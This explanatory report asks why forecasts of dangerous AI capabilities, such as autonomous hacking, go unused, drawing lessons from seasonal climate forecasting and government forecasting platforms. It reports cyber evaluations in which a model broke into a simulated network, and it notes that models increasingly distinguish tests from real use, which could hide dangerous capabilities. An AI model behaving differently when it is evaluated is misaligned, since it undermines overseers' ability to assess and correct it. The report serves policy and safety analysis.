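# Making Forecasts of Dangerous AI Capabilities Usable by Decision-Makers

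## What capability forecasts are and who must act on them

A capability forecast is a statement, ideally with a probability and a date, about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do. Forecasts of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, matter most to people who have to prepare: the head of a company with a model to release, a minister with a budget to divide, and a hospital manager whose computers are out of date. They also receive results from tests of existing AI systems.

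Accurate capability forecasts do not always lead to action. Information is useful if its producer expects it to help, and usable if the decision-maker can apply it to a real choice. The usability gap is the difference between the two.

### Capabilities, evaluations and forecasts

A capability is dangerous if it could cause serious harm, whether a person misuses it or the system acts unprompted. Autonomous hacking is a current example. One way a model can qualify for OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating is by being able to find and exploit zero-day flaws (weaknesses unknown to the software's maker) in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help.

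A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a system has such a capability. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, described a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network in which the institute's staff had not deliberately planted a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The conditions favoured the attacker because the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9 explained in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

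*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* contains an example of a capability forecast. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions) when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% probability of this happening by 2030. The median superforecaster gave the same probability for 2028, and the median member of the public for 2037.

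The panel also forecast the length of the longest tasks that any model would complete at that success rate by the end of 2026. Experts expected 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the research non-profit METR estimated 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already most of the increase that the experts expected by the end of the year.

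### Test results, forecasts and harm

Discussions of AI risk often confuse test results, capability forecasts and forecasts of harm. A test result describes what a system did in a test, such as "The model broke into a simulated network in 12 of 12 runs." A capability forecast describes what systems will be able to do by some date, such as "By 2028 AI systems will be able to break into most company networks." A forecast of harm describes the harm that would follow, such as "Attackers will use AI to shut down hospitals." Each needs evidence that the others do not supply.

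A test result depends heavily on the test. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, solved Zero Energy in all 11 runs that finished. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular had the same model look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the "Elite" class. Both sets of results are sound, but neither shows when a later model will solve Elite challenges. Tests can also miss an ability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

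Whether a capability leads to harm depends on who gets access, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products and when it measurably affects society. They cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both dates are now outdated, but the 69-year gap shows how much a forecast depends on which event forecasters are asked about.

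Recent cyberattacks show that harm does not follow neatly from advances in the most capable models. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the UK and US, warned that AI could transform hacking and cyber defence within months. Software makers then issued patches at record rates, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared by late September, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). In November the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and were mostly combining widely available hacking software with cheap open models. Anyone tracking only the scores of the most advanced models would have missed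 the tools used in most of these attacks.

Some forecasters explicitly link AI capabilities to risks. In one study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models achieved certain test results. The institute also found that the experts underestimated what existing models could do. Anyone who planned around the 0.3% may therefore have been assuming that models had not achieved those results when they already had.

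### The forms the information takes

Expert panels collect judgements. Some, like the survey on software tasks, ask for probabilities and dates, while others rank concerns. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, respondents most often put weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns, though only 26.8% did so. A ranking like that may help an official decide where to look, but it doesn't give a date to plan around.

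Trend extrapolation forecasts a capability by extending a measured curve. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the AI Security Institute tracks the length of the hacking tasks, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which implies multiplying by about 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which implies multiplying by about 5.9 in a year. For a model that manages 16-minute tasks, eight-hour tasks are nearly five doublings away, which would take 39 months at the slower rate and 23 at the faster. Soon after the February estimate, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the institute's longest tasks, each of eight hours or more, on every attempt. The institute does not offer its curve as a prediction, and says that its evidence cannot settle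 when AI will reach a given threshold or how it would fare against defended, real-world systems.

A scenario describes a possible course of events, with or without a probability, so that planners can prepare for it. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about worlds with slow and rapid AI progress. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2031 to reach $46 billion in the slow world and $70 billion in the rapid one, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025.

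Company system cards and government test reports mostly contain test results. A system card is a developer's description of a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. In its safety report for GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI states that the model resists jailbreaks (attempts to get round its safeguards) much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI is judging its own product here, although outside testers contributed. Government testers, such as the AI Security Institute, have no model to sell. The institute had studied more than 30 advanced systems within about two years, and its stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks.

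### Who must act, and how quickly

Four groups can act on this information, and some decide much faster than others. The times below are rough estimates based on recent cases.

| Who | What they decide | Usual time to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Whether and when to release a model, which safeguards to add, how to protect the model from theft | Days to weeks for a delay or a new safeguard; longer for security |
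| Regulators and ministers | Emergency restrictions, rules under existing law, budgets | Days to weeks for an emergency order; months to a year or more for rules and spending |
| Legislators | New powers, duties and liability | Years |
| Defenders, such as hospitals, banks and utilities | Which flaws to patch, which systems to disconnect or replace, how to keep working during an attack | Hours to weeks for a patch; months to years for a replacement |

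Companies can move fastest because few people need to agree. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model, SiliconANGLE reported. The company delayed the release. Within days it was offering vetted defenders a less restricted version of an older model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). It began to release Astra on 3 September. OpenAI acted without proof of danger. Bengio and colleagues describe several companies doing the same in 2025, when they added safeguards because tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons.

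Governments can act quickly when they already have the power to do so. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Funding takes longer. UK officials previewed Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents, in July 2026, and by November the government had allocated £60 million to its first phase (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). New laws take longer still. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, the Act came into force in August 2024, and the Commission's powers under it to restrict general-purpose models began only in August 2026.

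Defenders' ordinary practice falls far short of official advice. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC urged organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Yet even state-linked hackers often get in through flaws that already have a patch, and many organisations still run systems their makers no longer support. Defenders also have less time to prepare. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that models anyone can download trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The institute treats this gap as defenders' preparation time because users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model.

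A bank that can patch its software in two days can wait for a test to demonstrate a dangerous capability. A hospital that needs 18 months to replace its records system has to act on an uncertain forecast, because a test result would come too late for it to prepare. Ministers and legislators usually have to act on forecasts too. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

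### What makes a forecast good

An invented example helps explain the remaining terms. A hospital group runs 20 software products, and in a typical month attackers exploit eight of them. On 1 March a forecaster estimates the probability that attackers will exploit each product in April. Ten products get 70% and the other ten get 10%. In April attackers exploit seven products from the 70% group and one from the 10% group.

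These forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities closely match how often the events happen. Three products in the 70% group were untouched in April, but that does not make their forecasts wrong, since an event given a 70% probability should fail to happen about three times in ten. For the same reason, nobody can judge calibration from a single event.

Forecasts can be perfectly calibrated without helping the hospital decide what to patch first. A forecaster who gave every product the historical average of 40% would have matched the observed frequency exactly, because 8 of the 20 were exploited. Forecast skill measures the improvement over a simple baseline like this. One common method scores an event as 1 and a non-event as 0, then averages the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The careful forecaster's error is 0.15, which is 37.5% lower than the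 baseline's 0.24.

Suppose the hospital treats 70% as a warning and patches those ten products. It then has three false alarms (warnings with no event after them) and one miss (an event with no warning before it). Patching everything at 10% or above would have removed the miss but produced 12 false alarms.

Lead time can mean either the time between a warning and the event or the time an action needs before it takes effect. The hospital had at least 30 days' warning. Thirty days is plenty for a patch that takes ten days to test and install, but too short for replacing a product, which might take a year.

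Few forecasts of AI capabilities have been checked like this, because few have reached their dates. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. They also argue that decision-makers have underused even sound forecasts, partly because a 20% chance of some event gives them little idea whether a particular course of action would change it. Similarly, before the hospital manager can act on a well-calibrated 70%, she needs to know which wards depend on the product, what the patch would interrupt, how likely an attack must be to justify the interruption, and who has the authority to order it.

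## Why skilful seasonal climate forecasts often went unused

Climate scientists ran into the hospital manager's problem in the 1990s. Over the previous decade they had learned to predict El Niño, an irregular warming of the tropical Pacific that shifts rainfall across much of the world. The El Niño of 1982–83 caused at least $8 billion in losses and up to 2,000 deaths, according to *The Application of Seasonal to Interannual Climate Forecasts Based on El Niño* (Orlove and Tosteson, 1999). Forecasters assumed that people who manage water, crops and fisheries would be eager for a warning of the next one. Many ignored the forecasts, and social scientists spent the following two decades asking them why.

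### What a seasonal forecast contains

A seasonal forecast gives probabilities for average conditions over a month or a season, such as total rainfall, up to about a year ahead, rather than predicting day-to-day weather. In October 1997, the official forecast for southern California gave a 50% chance of above-normal rainfall in the coming January to March, a 30% chance of normal rainfall and a 20% chance of below-normal rainfall, according to Columbia University's *Orange County Sanitation District Response to El Niño forecast*. The forecast did not indicate which week a storm would arrive or which valley it would flood.

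Seasonal forecasts are most skilful in regions where the Pacific strongly affects the weather, and in years with an El Niño or its cool counterpart, La Niña, because forecasters get much of their information from these events. Livezey and Mayes (2004), in *Value of climate forecasts with marginal to modest skill to real users*, wrote that climate predictions had "at best modest skill" and often little or none without a strong signal from the Pacific. That signal is fairly strong in north-east Brazil and southern California and weaker in Washington DC. Forecast quality is low in Europe.

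A seasonal forecast can be valuable even if it is only slightly more accurate than the historical average, because someone who makes the same decision every year, such as how full to keep a reservoir, should gain from it over time. Economists had made this argument about weather information since at least 1960, and it led forecasters to expect quick adoption. But the argument holds only if users can act differently when the odds change and would benefit from doing so.

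### From useful to usable

Most forecasters followed what critics call the "loading dock" model, in which scientists choose the question, produce the information and leave it for users to collect. *Barriers and enablers to the use of seasonal climate forecasts amongst organisations* (Bruno Soares and Dessai, 2016) traces the model to the assumptions that society automatically benefits from whatever researchers find interesting and that more information leads to better decisions.

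Both assumptions leave out what happens after a forecast is delivered. *Narrowing the climate information usability gap* (Lemos, Kirchhoff and Ramprasad, 2012) argues that producers and users misjudge each other. Producers think they know what users need, but rarely understand how users make decisions. Users may not see how a forecast could help, or may expect far too much of it. These misjudgements create the usability gap, and its size depends on what the paper calls fit, interplay and interaction.

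Fit is how well users think the information suits their decision, including its accuracy, timing and relevance. One European organisation in the transport and emergency services sector told Bruno Soares and Dessai that it planned much of its work about a year and a half ahead. A seasonal forecast that arrived two months before the season was therefore of little use, and greater accuracy alone would not have helped.

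Interplay is how new information combines with the knowledge and routines an organisation already has. In the south-western United States, researchers did the customising that forecasters usually neglect, tailoring climate information for water managers and building it into models of the water system. The managers still did not use it, because they relied on older routines, such as those embedded in environmental impact statements.

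Interaction is the amount and quality of contact between producers and users. Lemos and colleagues report that water managers in the Pacific Northwest trusted climate model results because they had followed the models' development over many years and seen how scientists produced the results. Contact can also improve fit, since a scientist who talks to a reservoir manager learns when the manager has to make decisions.

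The framework synthesizes case studies, mostly of seasonal forecasts, so it helps to diagnose a particular failure but does not measure how much each factor matters. Its creators also acknowledge that a small number of scientists cannot hold long conversations with every farmer and water company.

### What 75 European organisations said

Between June 2013 and June 2014, Bruno Soares and Dessai interviewed 75 organisations across Europe, in sectors including energy, transport, water, farming, tourism and health. Fifty did not use seasonal forecasts. Of those 50, fourteen cited unreliability, ten said the forecasts were irrelevant to their work, and seven did not know what was available. Two mentioned the money and internal negotiation that adoption would take, two preferred to analyse historical records, two did not see what the forecasts would add, and one received them too late.

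Unreliability was the most common complaint, but only 14 of the 50 made it. Some organisations found the forecasts irrelevant because they were not responsible for any work that a forecast could inform. Others, particularly small tourism businesses, found them irrelevant because they reacted to the weather as it came and checked ordinary forecasts online. None of the nine tourism organisations used seasonal forecasts, while eight of the 13 energy organisations did.

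Even the 25 users did not all think the forecasts were reliable. Twelve only kept them in mind as a rough indication of what might be coming. The other 13 used them, or were trying to use them, to help plan maintenance, emergency work or outside contracts. An organisation responsible for roads, for instance, timed its contracts to avoid resurfacing in a wet November. Nobody had made the forecasts part of a routine operating procedure, although one organisation was working on it.

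The users all had access to forecasts through a relationship with the people who produced them. Nine were large private companies, which typically dealt with several suppliers and often employed their own specialists. One energy company had hired someone more than ten years earlier specifically to find out whether seasonal forecasts contained anything useful. Another nine were mainly government bodies that received forecasts from a national weather service or the European forecasting centre, often under standing agreements between public agencies. Four had looser contact with the producers, usually through a contract for other weather information, and took the seasonal forecasts from a website.

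Money and expertise also helped organisations use forecasts. Three large organisations dealt with low reliability by comparing forecasts from different suppliers, which a small hotel could not have done, and treated any disagreement as information about how uncertain the season was.

These interviews do not show that contact with forecasters causes organisations to use forecasts. An energy trader who already wants an advantage over competitors will look for forecasters, so the interest may come before the contact. The sample may also overstate how widely forecasts are used across Europe, because 37 of the 75 organisations had agreed to take part in the researchers' own forecasting project from the start.

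### When ignoring a forecast is sensible

Some of the 50 non-users were probably right not to use seasonal forecasts. In a region where a forecast barely improves on the historical average, an organisation that hires staff to interpret it may never recover the cost. Two of the 25 organisations that did use the forecasts used them to develop products for clients outside Europe, where skill was higher. One of the two, an energy organisation, said its forecasts for tropical countries had a predictability "which is not zero".

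A skilful forecast can be of no use to someone whose best action is the same whatever the forecast. The US National Academies' *Making Climate Forecasts Matter* (1999) gives the example of farmers in semi-arid areas that depend on the monsoon. Between 10% and 15% of them would lose money by planting in a bad year, so they might skip planting if one were forecast. Most can expect a profit even in a dry season. No farmer can start work before the rains arrive, so knowing the date in advance brings no benefit, and a forecast of how much rain will fall makes no difference to a farmer who would plant the same crop in the same way regardless.

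A low rate of use is therefore weak evidence of failure unless there is also evidence that someone could have acted differently and would have gained. Cases from Ceará, Peru and the United States provide some of that evidence, along with more examples of people who had good reasons to do nothing.

### Drought and politics in Ceará

Ceará, a semi-arid state in north-east Brazil, looked like an ideal place to use seasonal forecasts. El Niño strongly influences its rainy season, droughts regularly destroy its crops, and the state had its own forecasting agency, FUNCEME. For *The social and policy implications of seasonal forecasting*, Lemos, Nelson and colleagues surveyed 484 households there in 1998 and 120 in 2000, and interviewed officials and community members. Almost every household knew of FUNCEME and followed its forecasts on radio or television, but most farmers had few ways to respond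 to them.

The agency was politically useful before it issued any seasonal forecasts. It used to seed clouds over the state from aeroplanes, with scarcely any documented success, and politicians requested flights over their strongholds around election time. In the early 1990s it began to release seasonal forecasts regularly. When it predicted a drought for 1992, the state governor toured the countryside to vouch for the prediction and promote his plan for coping with it.

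The 1992 forecast became famous. According to a widely repeated account, Ceará's grain harvest that year reached 80% of the average, compared with 15% in the drought of 1987, when officials had no forecast. Lemos and colleagues checked official figures and found 61% for 1992 and 36% for 1987, which reduces the improvement from 65 percentage points to 25. The forecast can't explain all of that improvement, because the 1987 drought was also more severe, with rainfall 30% below normal compared with 23% in 1992. How the rain was spread across the season and the state probably mattered as well.

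FUNCEME's reputation did not last. The agency predicted that the drought would end in 1993, but Ceará had one of its driest seasons on record. The agency's president left soon afterwards.

By then the state had tied help for farmers to FUNCEME's announcements. Under a programme called Hora de Plantar ("time to plant"), officials bought high-quality seed and held it back until the agency found that the soil in a municipality was moist enough for crops to survive. They wanted to stop farmers from wasting good seed on a false start to the rains. The Bank of Brazil, the main source of subsidised farm loans, reduced credit for subsistence farmers when the agency forecast a poor season.

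Farmers in Ceará traditionally plant with the first rains and replant if the crop dies. Now they sometimes had wet fields but no government seed. The agency's soil-moisture model used rainfall measured in the main town of each municipality, although rainfall varied a lot between farms. In the survey, 43% complained that the seed came late. Lemos and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether the seasonal forecast affected the release of seed or officials used only the soil-moisture model. Farmers widely believed that the forecast did affect it, and they blamed FUNCEME.

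In 1997 the agency forecast below-average, unevenly distributed rainfall. When it rained at the start of the season, critics attacked the forecast as wrong. By the middle of the season the rain had stopped and the forecast had proved correct, but the impression that it was wrong persisted.

Farmers who believed the forecast often had no way to use it. Large ranchers could perhaps move their cattle to wetter states, and farmers with irrigation could switch crops to profit from expected shortages. Poorer families had neither option, and 60% of the surveyed households were in the study's most vulnerable category. The state pension and money from children who had moved away were families' main protection from the drought. A better forecast would have changed little for poorer families unless they also had land, credit or irrigation.

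Public officials had more freedom to act on forecasts, but many did not. None of the six local authorities in the study area prepared for the 1998 drought, despite a strong forecast of low rainfall. Drought relief in the region had long depended on patronage, and local leaders often gained politically from a crisis, so they had little incentive to prevent one.

State officials liked forecasts because a decision that appeared to rest on science was easier to defend against political interference and public complaints. This had good effects in emergency relief, where it helped open up a system that local bosses had controlled, but in the seed programme it shut farmers out of decisions about their own planting. FUNCEME's technicians followed the loading-dock model. They thought that their job was to improve the forecasts and that they could do little about how anyone applied them. The state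 government later stopped tying the supply of seed and credit to the forecast, and FUNCEME started working with the advisers who visit farms.

### Who gained in the Peruvian fishery

When the Bank of Brazil lent less before a forecast drought, it reduced its own risk but left farmers with less money to plant. Anyone counting forecast users would have recorded the bank's decision as a success. *Effective & Equitable Dissemination of Seasonal-to-Interannual Climate Forecasts* (Broad, Pfaff and Glantz, 2002) raises this problem, drawing on a study of how forecasts were used and not used in Peru's fishery during the 1997–98 El Niño.

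A forecast could fail to benefit society because some people have limited access to it, some do not understand it, and some react in ways its producers did not intend. The first two problems have been seen in Europe and Ceará. Unintended reactions are harder to deal with, because better distribution and clearer wording may produce more of them.

Broad and colleagues also want forecasters to consider the effects on workers, companies, consumers, different regions and future generations separately, rather than assume a single benefit to "society". In an invented example, a fishing company learns in June that warm water will probably drive the fish away by September, so it dismisses its crews in July and saves two months of wages. The forecast was accurate and the company used it well, but the crews lost their income two months earlier than they would have without it. If they had also heard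 the forecast in June, they could at least have started looking for other work.

Forecasters' choices about whom to tell first, through which channels and in how much detail therefore affect who benefits. Broad and colleagues argue that forecasters should consider these effects before releasing a forecast. Under the loading-dock model nobody considers them, and the people best equipped to collect the information get most of the benefit.

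Forecasts of the 1997–98 El Niño had mixed results elsewhere too. The National Academies reported that some people and organisations acted on accurate forecasts and avoided worse damage, while many others in the same areas did not hear them or did not respond appropriately. In other areas the forecasts were wrong, and people prepared for disasters that did not happen.

### Blame and routine among US water managers

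American water managers had more money and expertise than Ceará's farmers, and their government supplied the forecasts, but few used them. To find out why, Rayner, Lach and Ingram (2005) carried out more than 120 interviews for *Weather Forecasts are for Wimps* in southern California, the Pacific Northwest and the Washington DC area. They chose people through contacts and recommendations to trace how information moved through organisations. Their findings explain how these managers thought, but cannot show what share of American water managers thought the same way.

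The usual explanation was that the forecasts were unreliable, but only one interviewee had any direct information about their accuracy. The forecasts did have limited skill, as they had only a slightly better than 50% chance of correctly predicting whether conditions across several states would be above, near or below average. Several interviewees demanded at least 90% confidence but struggled to say why they had chosen that figure or what it would mean. Emergency managers who said they would need proven accuracy before taking precautions had sandbagged buildings and plugged manhole covers in 1997, when the public was worried about El Niño.

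Rayner and colleagues found a better explanation in how managers expected others to judge them. The public expects water to be safe, cheap and always available, and notices a water agency mainly when something goes wrong. Managers said they knew they were doing well when customers were not "storming the building". People would soon forget a bad result from an established procedure, but if a new method led to the same result, "heads will roll". A good result would attract little attention with either method.

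To illustrate the strength of this incentive with invented numbers, suppose the established method gives a 10% chance of a water shortage in a given year, and a method that uses seasonal forecasts reduces it to 6%. Customers are clearly better off with the forecasts. But the manager compares expected blame, the chance of a shortage multiplied by the penalty for it. The old method is safer for the manager if the penalty for a shortage under the new one is more than 1.67 times as large (10 divided by 6). Losing a job is surely more than 1.67 times as bad as receiving a complaint that people soon forget.

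Better forecasts would help only slowly here. Even if they cut the chance of a shortage to 2%, the manager would still prefer the old method whenever the penalty for a failed innovation was more than five times the penalty for failing with the old method. Official approval could change the manager's choice faster by lowering that penalty. Managers said they could defend using a technique once the US Army Corps of Engineers had certified it, but the Corps took 10 to 15 years to bring an innovation into standard practice.

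Other research also suggests that perceived reliability does not drive forecast use. For *Feeling at risk matters* (2005), O'Connor, Yarnal and colleagues surveyed managers of community water systems in South Carolina and in Pennsylvania's Susquehanna River Basin. Managers who considered forecasts reliable were no more likely to use them than those who considered them unreliable.

Fear of blame can also encourage managers to use forecasts. According to Lemos and colleagues, managers in Australia, where water was very scarce, felt that ignoring climate information was riskier than using it. They expected the public to be angry if their plans left out a known threat to the water supply. The American managers who put out sandbags in 1997 may have reasoned the same way, since everyone had heard the warning.

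A few people had reasons to want worse forecasts. A construction manager at a Californian utility had to take disruptive measures against erosion whenever forecasters predicted a storm, but nobody held him responsible for damage from storms they had not predicted. More skilful forecasts would have given him more work and made him responsible for more of the damage.

Many obstacles to using the forecasts were unrelated to blame. Contracts, water rights and federal rules limited when managers could store or release water. Forecasts covered whole regions, but one Californian official needed to know which canyon would get the rain. Some managers expected replacing leaky pipes to improve reliability more than forecasts would. Interviewees described the constraints in their own sector but assumed another sector was free of them. Water suppliers recommended the forecasts to hydroelectric companies,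 which recommended them to emergency managers, who were sure farmers with irrigation would benefit. Those farmers already had seasonal forecasts and wanted at least five years of evidence that the new ones were better.

The managers' caution may also have served the public better than it appears. An agency that trusts forecasts can keep less water in reserve and operate more cheaply in most years, but with less protection against a rare drought. Rayner and colleagues warn that a single extreme event could wipe out the savings, and they do not claim that greater reliance on the forecasts of the time would have left society better off.

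Forecasts did appeal to groups that were unhappy with existing arrangements. New evidence was an opportunity for fish scientists representing Native American interests, because the established procedures had not been working in their favour. They pushed for the forecasts to be included in models of the Columbia River. The Corps of Engineers reran its model with the forecasts and changed its position on water levels for the spawning season.

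### Separating the causes

The right remedy depends on why a forecast went unused. More research can improve a poor forecast, but it does not help a manager who receives the forecast too late or a farmer who cannot afford to change crops. The table groups the main causes accordingly. Here, "poor fit" also covers an organisation's routines, its incentives and its contact with forecasters.

| Type of problem | Cause of non-use | Evidence |
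|---|---|---|
| Poor forecast | Skill is too low to justify the effort | 14 of 50 European non-users cited unreliability, in a region where skill was low (Bruno Soares and Dessai) |
| Poor fit | The forecast arrives too late | A European organisation planned about 18 months ahead and received forecasts two months ahead (Bruno Soares and Dessai) |
| Poor fit | The forecast covers too large an area | A Californian official needed to know which canyon would get rain (Rayner and colleagues) |
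| Poor fit | Users do not know what is available | 7 of 50 European non-users (Bruno Soares and Dessai) |
| Poor fit | Managers expect more blame if a new method fails | Interviews in three US regions (Rayner and colleagues) |
| Inability to act | Users lack money, land or alternatives | Most farmers in Ceará had few ways to respond, even to an accurate forecast (Lemos, Nelson and colleagues) |
| Inability to act | Laws, contracts or existing infrastructure fix the decision | Interviews with US water suppliers and hydroelectric companies (Rayner and colleagues) |

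## Whether the climate lessons apply to AI forecasts

Researchers have questioned hundreds of farmers, water managers and companies about seasonal forecasts. There is much less evidence on how officials use AI forecasts, and most of it is testimony from people who work in policy. The most detailed evidence comes from geopolitical forecasting, a related field in which US intelligence agencies paid for accurate forecasts and then hardly used them.

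### Accurate forecasts that analysts ignored

In 2010 the agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network. Participants traded options that paid out if an event happened, so a price of $0.60 for an option that paid $1 implied a probability of about 60%. About 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts, which were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. Yet one national security professional estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports ever cited the market, and its funding ran out in 2020. To find out why, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed this person and 24 others for *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*.

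Fifteen of the 25 pointed to bureaucratic politics, 14 to a lack of interest among decision-makers, and 12 to ignorance or doubt about the forecasts' accuracy. Only two mentioned difficulty of use and two mentioned opaque methods, so a more convenient website would have solved little.

The main bureaucratic problem was that no office was responsible for getting forecasts into reports. The National Intelligence Council took on the market, then handed it back to the research agency that had helped launch it. The agency decided that running a finished system was outside its remit. One interviewee suspected that middle managers feared a record of their mistakes, much as American water managers feared blame for trying a new method. Others doubted that the forecasts mattered to decisions. One said that most high-stakes choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%, and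 another thought the tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful".

These counts are only a rough guide to which barriers mattered most. Samotin and colleagues asked how to make future programmes last, not directly why the old one had failed. They counted an answer towards an explanation if any one of the three researchers thought it fitted. They also recruited people who already knew about the forecasting programmes, so their sample leaves out analysts who had never heard of the market.

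### What happened to the government platforms

Few American forecasting programmes have lasted. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) lists 14 that the US government started between 1994 and 2021. Twelve, including the prediction market, were over by the end of 2021. Some were research projects or competitions that probably had an end date from the start. But Ciocca and colleagues think this was part of the problem, because researchers improved the science of forecasting without a clear user in mind, and no agency was ready to take over when the research money stopped.

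INFER, one of the two survivors, used philanthropic seed money to open a public forecasting site and hoped to expand to classified government networks, according to RAND, which later took it over. In May 2025, RAND still wanted to make it the world's leading source of crowd forecasts on policy. The platform has since closed. By then, 3,433 people had made about 200,000 forecasts on it. RAND gives no reason for the closure in its closing notice.

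The fate of the British platform, Cosmic Bazaar, is less clear. It opened in April 2020, and its users included diplomats, police officers and spies, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). INFER (2023) put the number of forecasters at 2,000, and Ciocca and colleagues cited the platform as a success. In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) advertised for a supplier of crowd forecasting software. A former UK Treasury official wrote that the government closed its internal forecasting market, but it is unclear whether anything replaced it.

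The platforms that closed may still have produced useful forecasts, but they seem to have lacked a powerful user who would miss them. Several of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed said that a programme needs a senior "champion", preferably one who controls a budget. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, adds that the early American tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and score over questions that mattered to policy.

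### What people in policy say

According to the same former Treasury official, written advice has to pass through senior officials and the minister's private office, who are likely to send back a probability stated as a bare percentage because it is too technical. If the number does reach the minister, the minister may not know what to do with it. The official had worked with ministers who could not read a graph properly. Senior civil servants often wanted help working out which risks to worry about, and precise answers to other people's questions did not provide it.

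This is one person's recollection, and that person works on bringing forecasting into government, so has a reason to blame how forecasts are delivered rather than the forecasts themselves. American officials may also be more receptive to numbers, since most of those Ciocca and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to words such as "likely". But other insiders also wanted more than a probability. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, reports that Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's chief adviser early in the COVID-19 pandemic, found explanations of what was going on more useful than forecasts.

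In *Powerless Predictions*, Anton Leicht makes the related complaint that some people forecast AI progress in detail and others draft and promote AI laws, but almost nobody works out what the forecasts imply for political strategy. In 2023, for example, campaigners backed rules for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Training compute was becoming a less precise guide to a model's abilities, and Leicht thinks this contributed to the veto of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Opportunities to pass AI laws arise suddenly, perhaps after the first serious misuse, and don't last long. Leicht therefore wants each campaign group to bet on one specific course of AI progress, build the alliances it would require, and accept that the group may become nearly obsolete if the bet is wrong.

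The argument is plausible but hard to test, because a group with excellent foresight might still have lost to opposing economic interests. It also addresses campaigners, for whom one group's failure is tolerable if another has bet correctly, whereas a government has to cope with whatever happens.

Sarma and colleagues give governments nearly the opposite advice in their RAND review of forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They recommend using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, instead of planning around a single date. Defence planners already prepare this way for attacks they consider unlikely, without first agreeing on the probability. Governments would also name developments that should make them reassess their plans, such as AI systems completing software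 projects that last several weeks or automating more than half of AI research.

The review stops short of recommending automatic responses. AI systems have passed many milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, but no single one changed policy dramatically. The review attributes officials' underuse of forecasts to the fact that a probability does not show what difference a decision would make, which is consistent with the intelligence interviews. But the review synthesizes forecasting methods, and language models did most of the drafting, which the human researchers then checked, so it is better evidence about the forecasts than about the officials who receive them.

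### Does a closer date change minds?

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people's views depend on how soon AI is forecast to arrive (UC Merced, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, 2025). They randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to a control group or to one of three messages forecasting job losses from "transformative AI" in 2026, 2030 or 2060. In general, people given an earlier date were no more worried about job losses than those given a later one, and no more likely to support a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three messages increased concern about unemployment but did not change which policies people supported.

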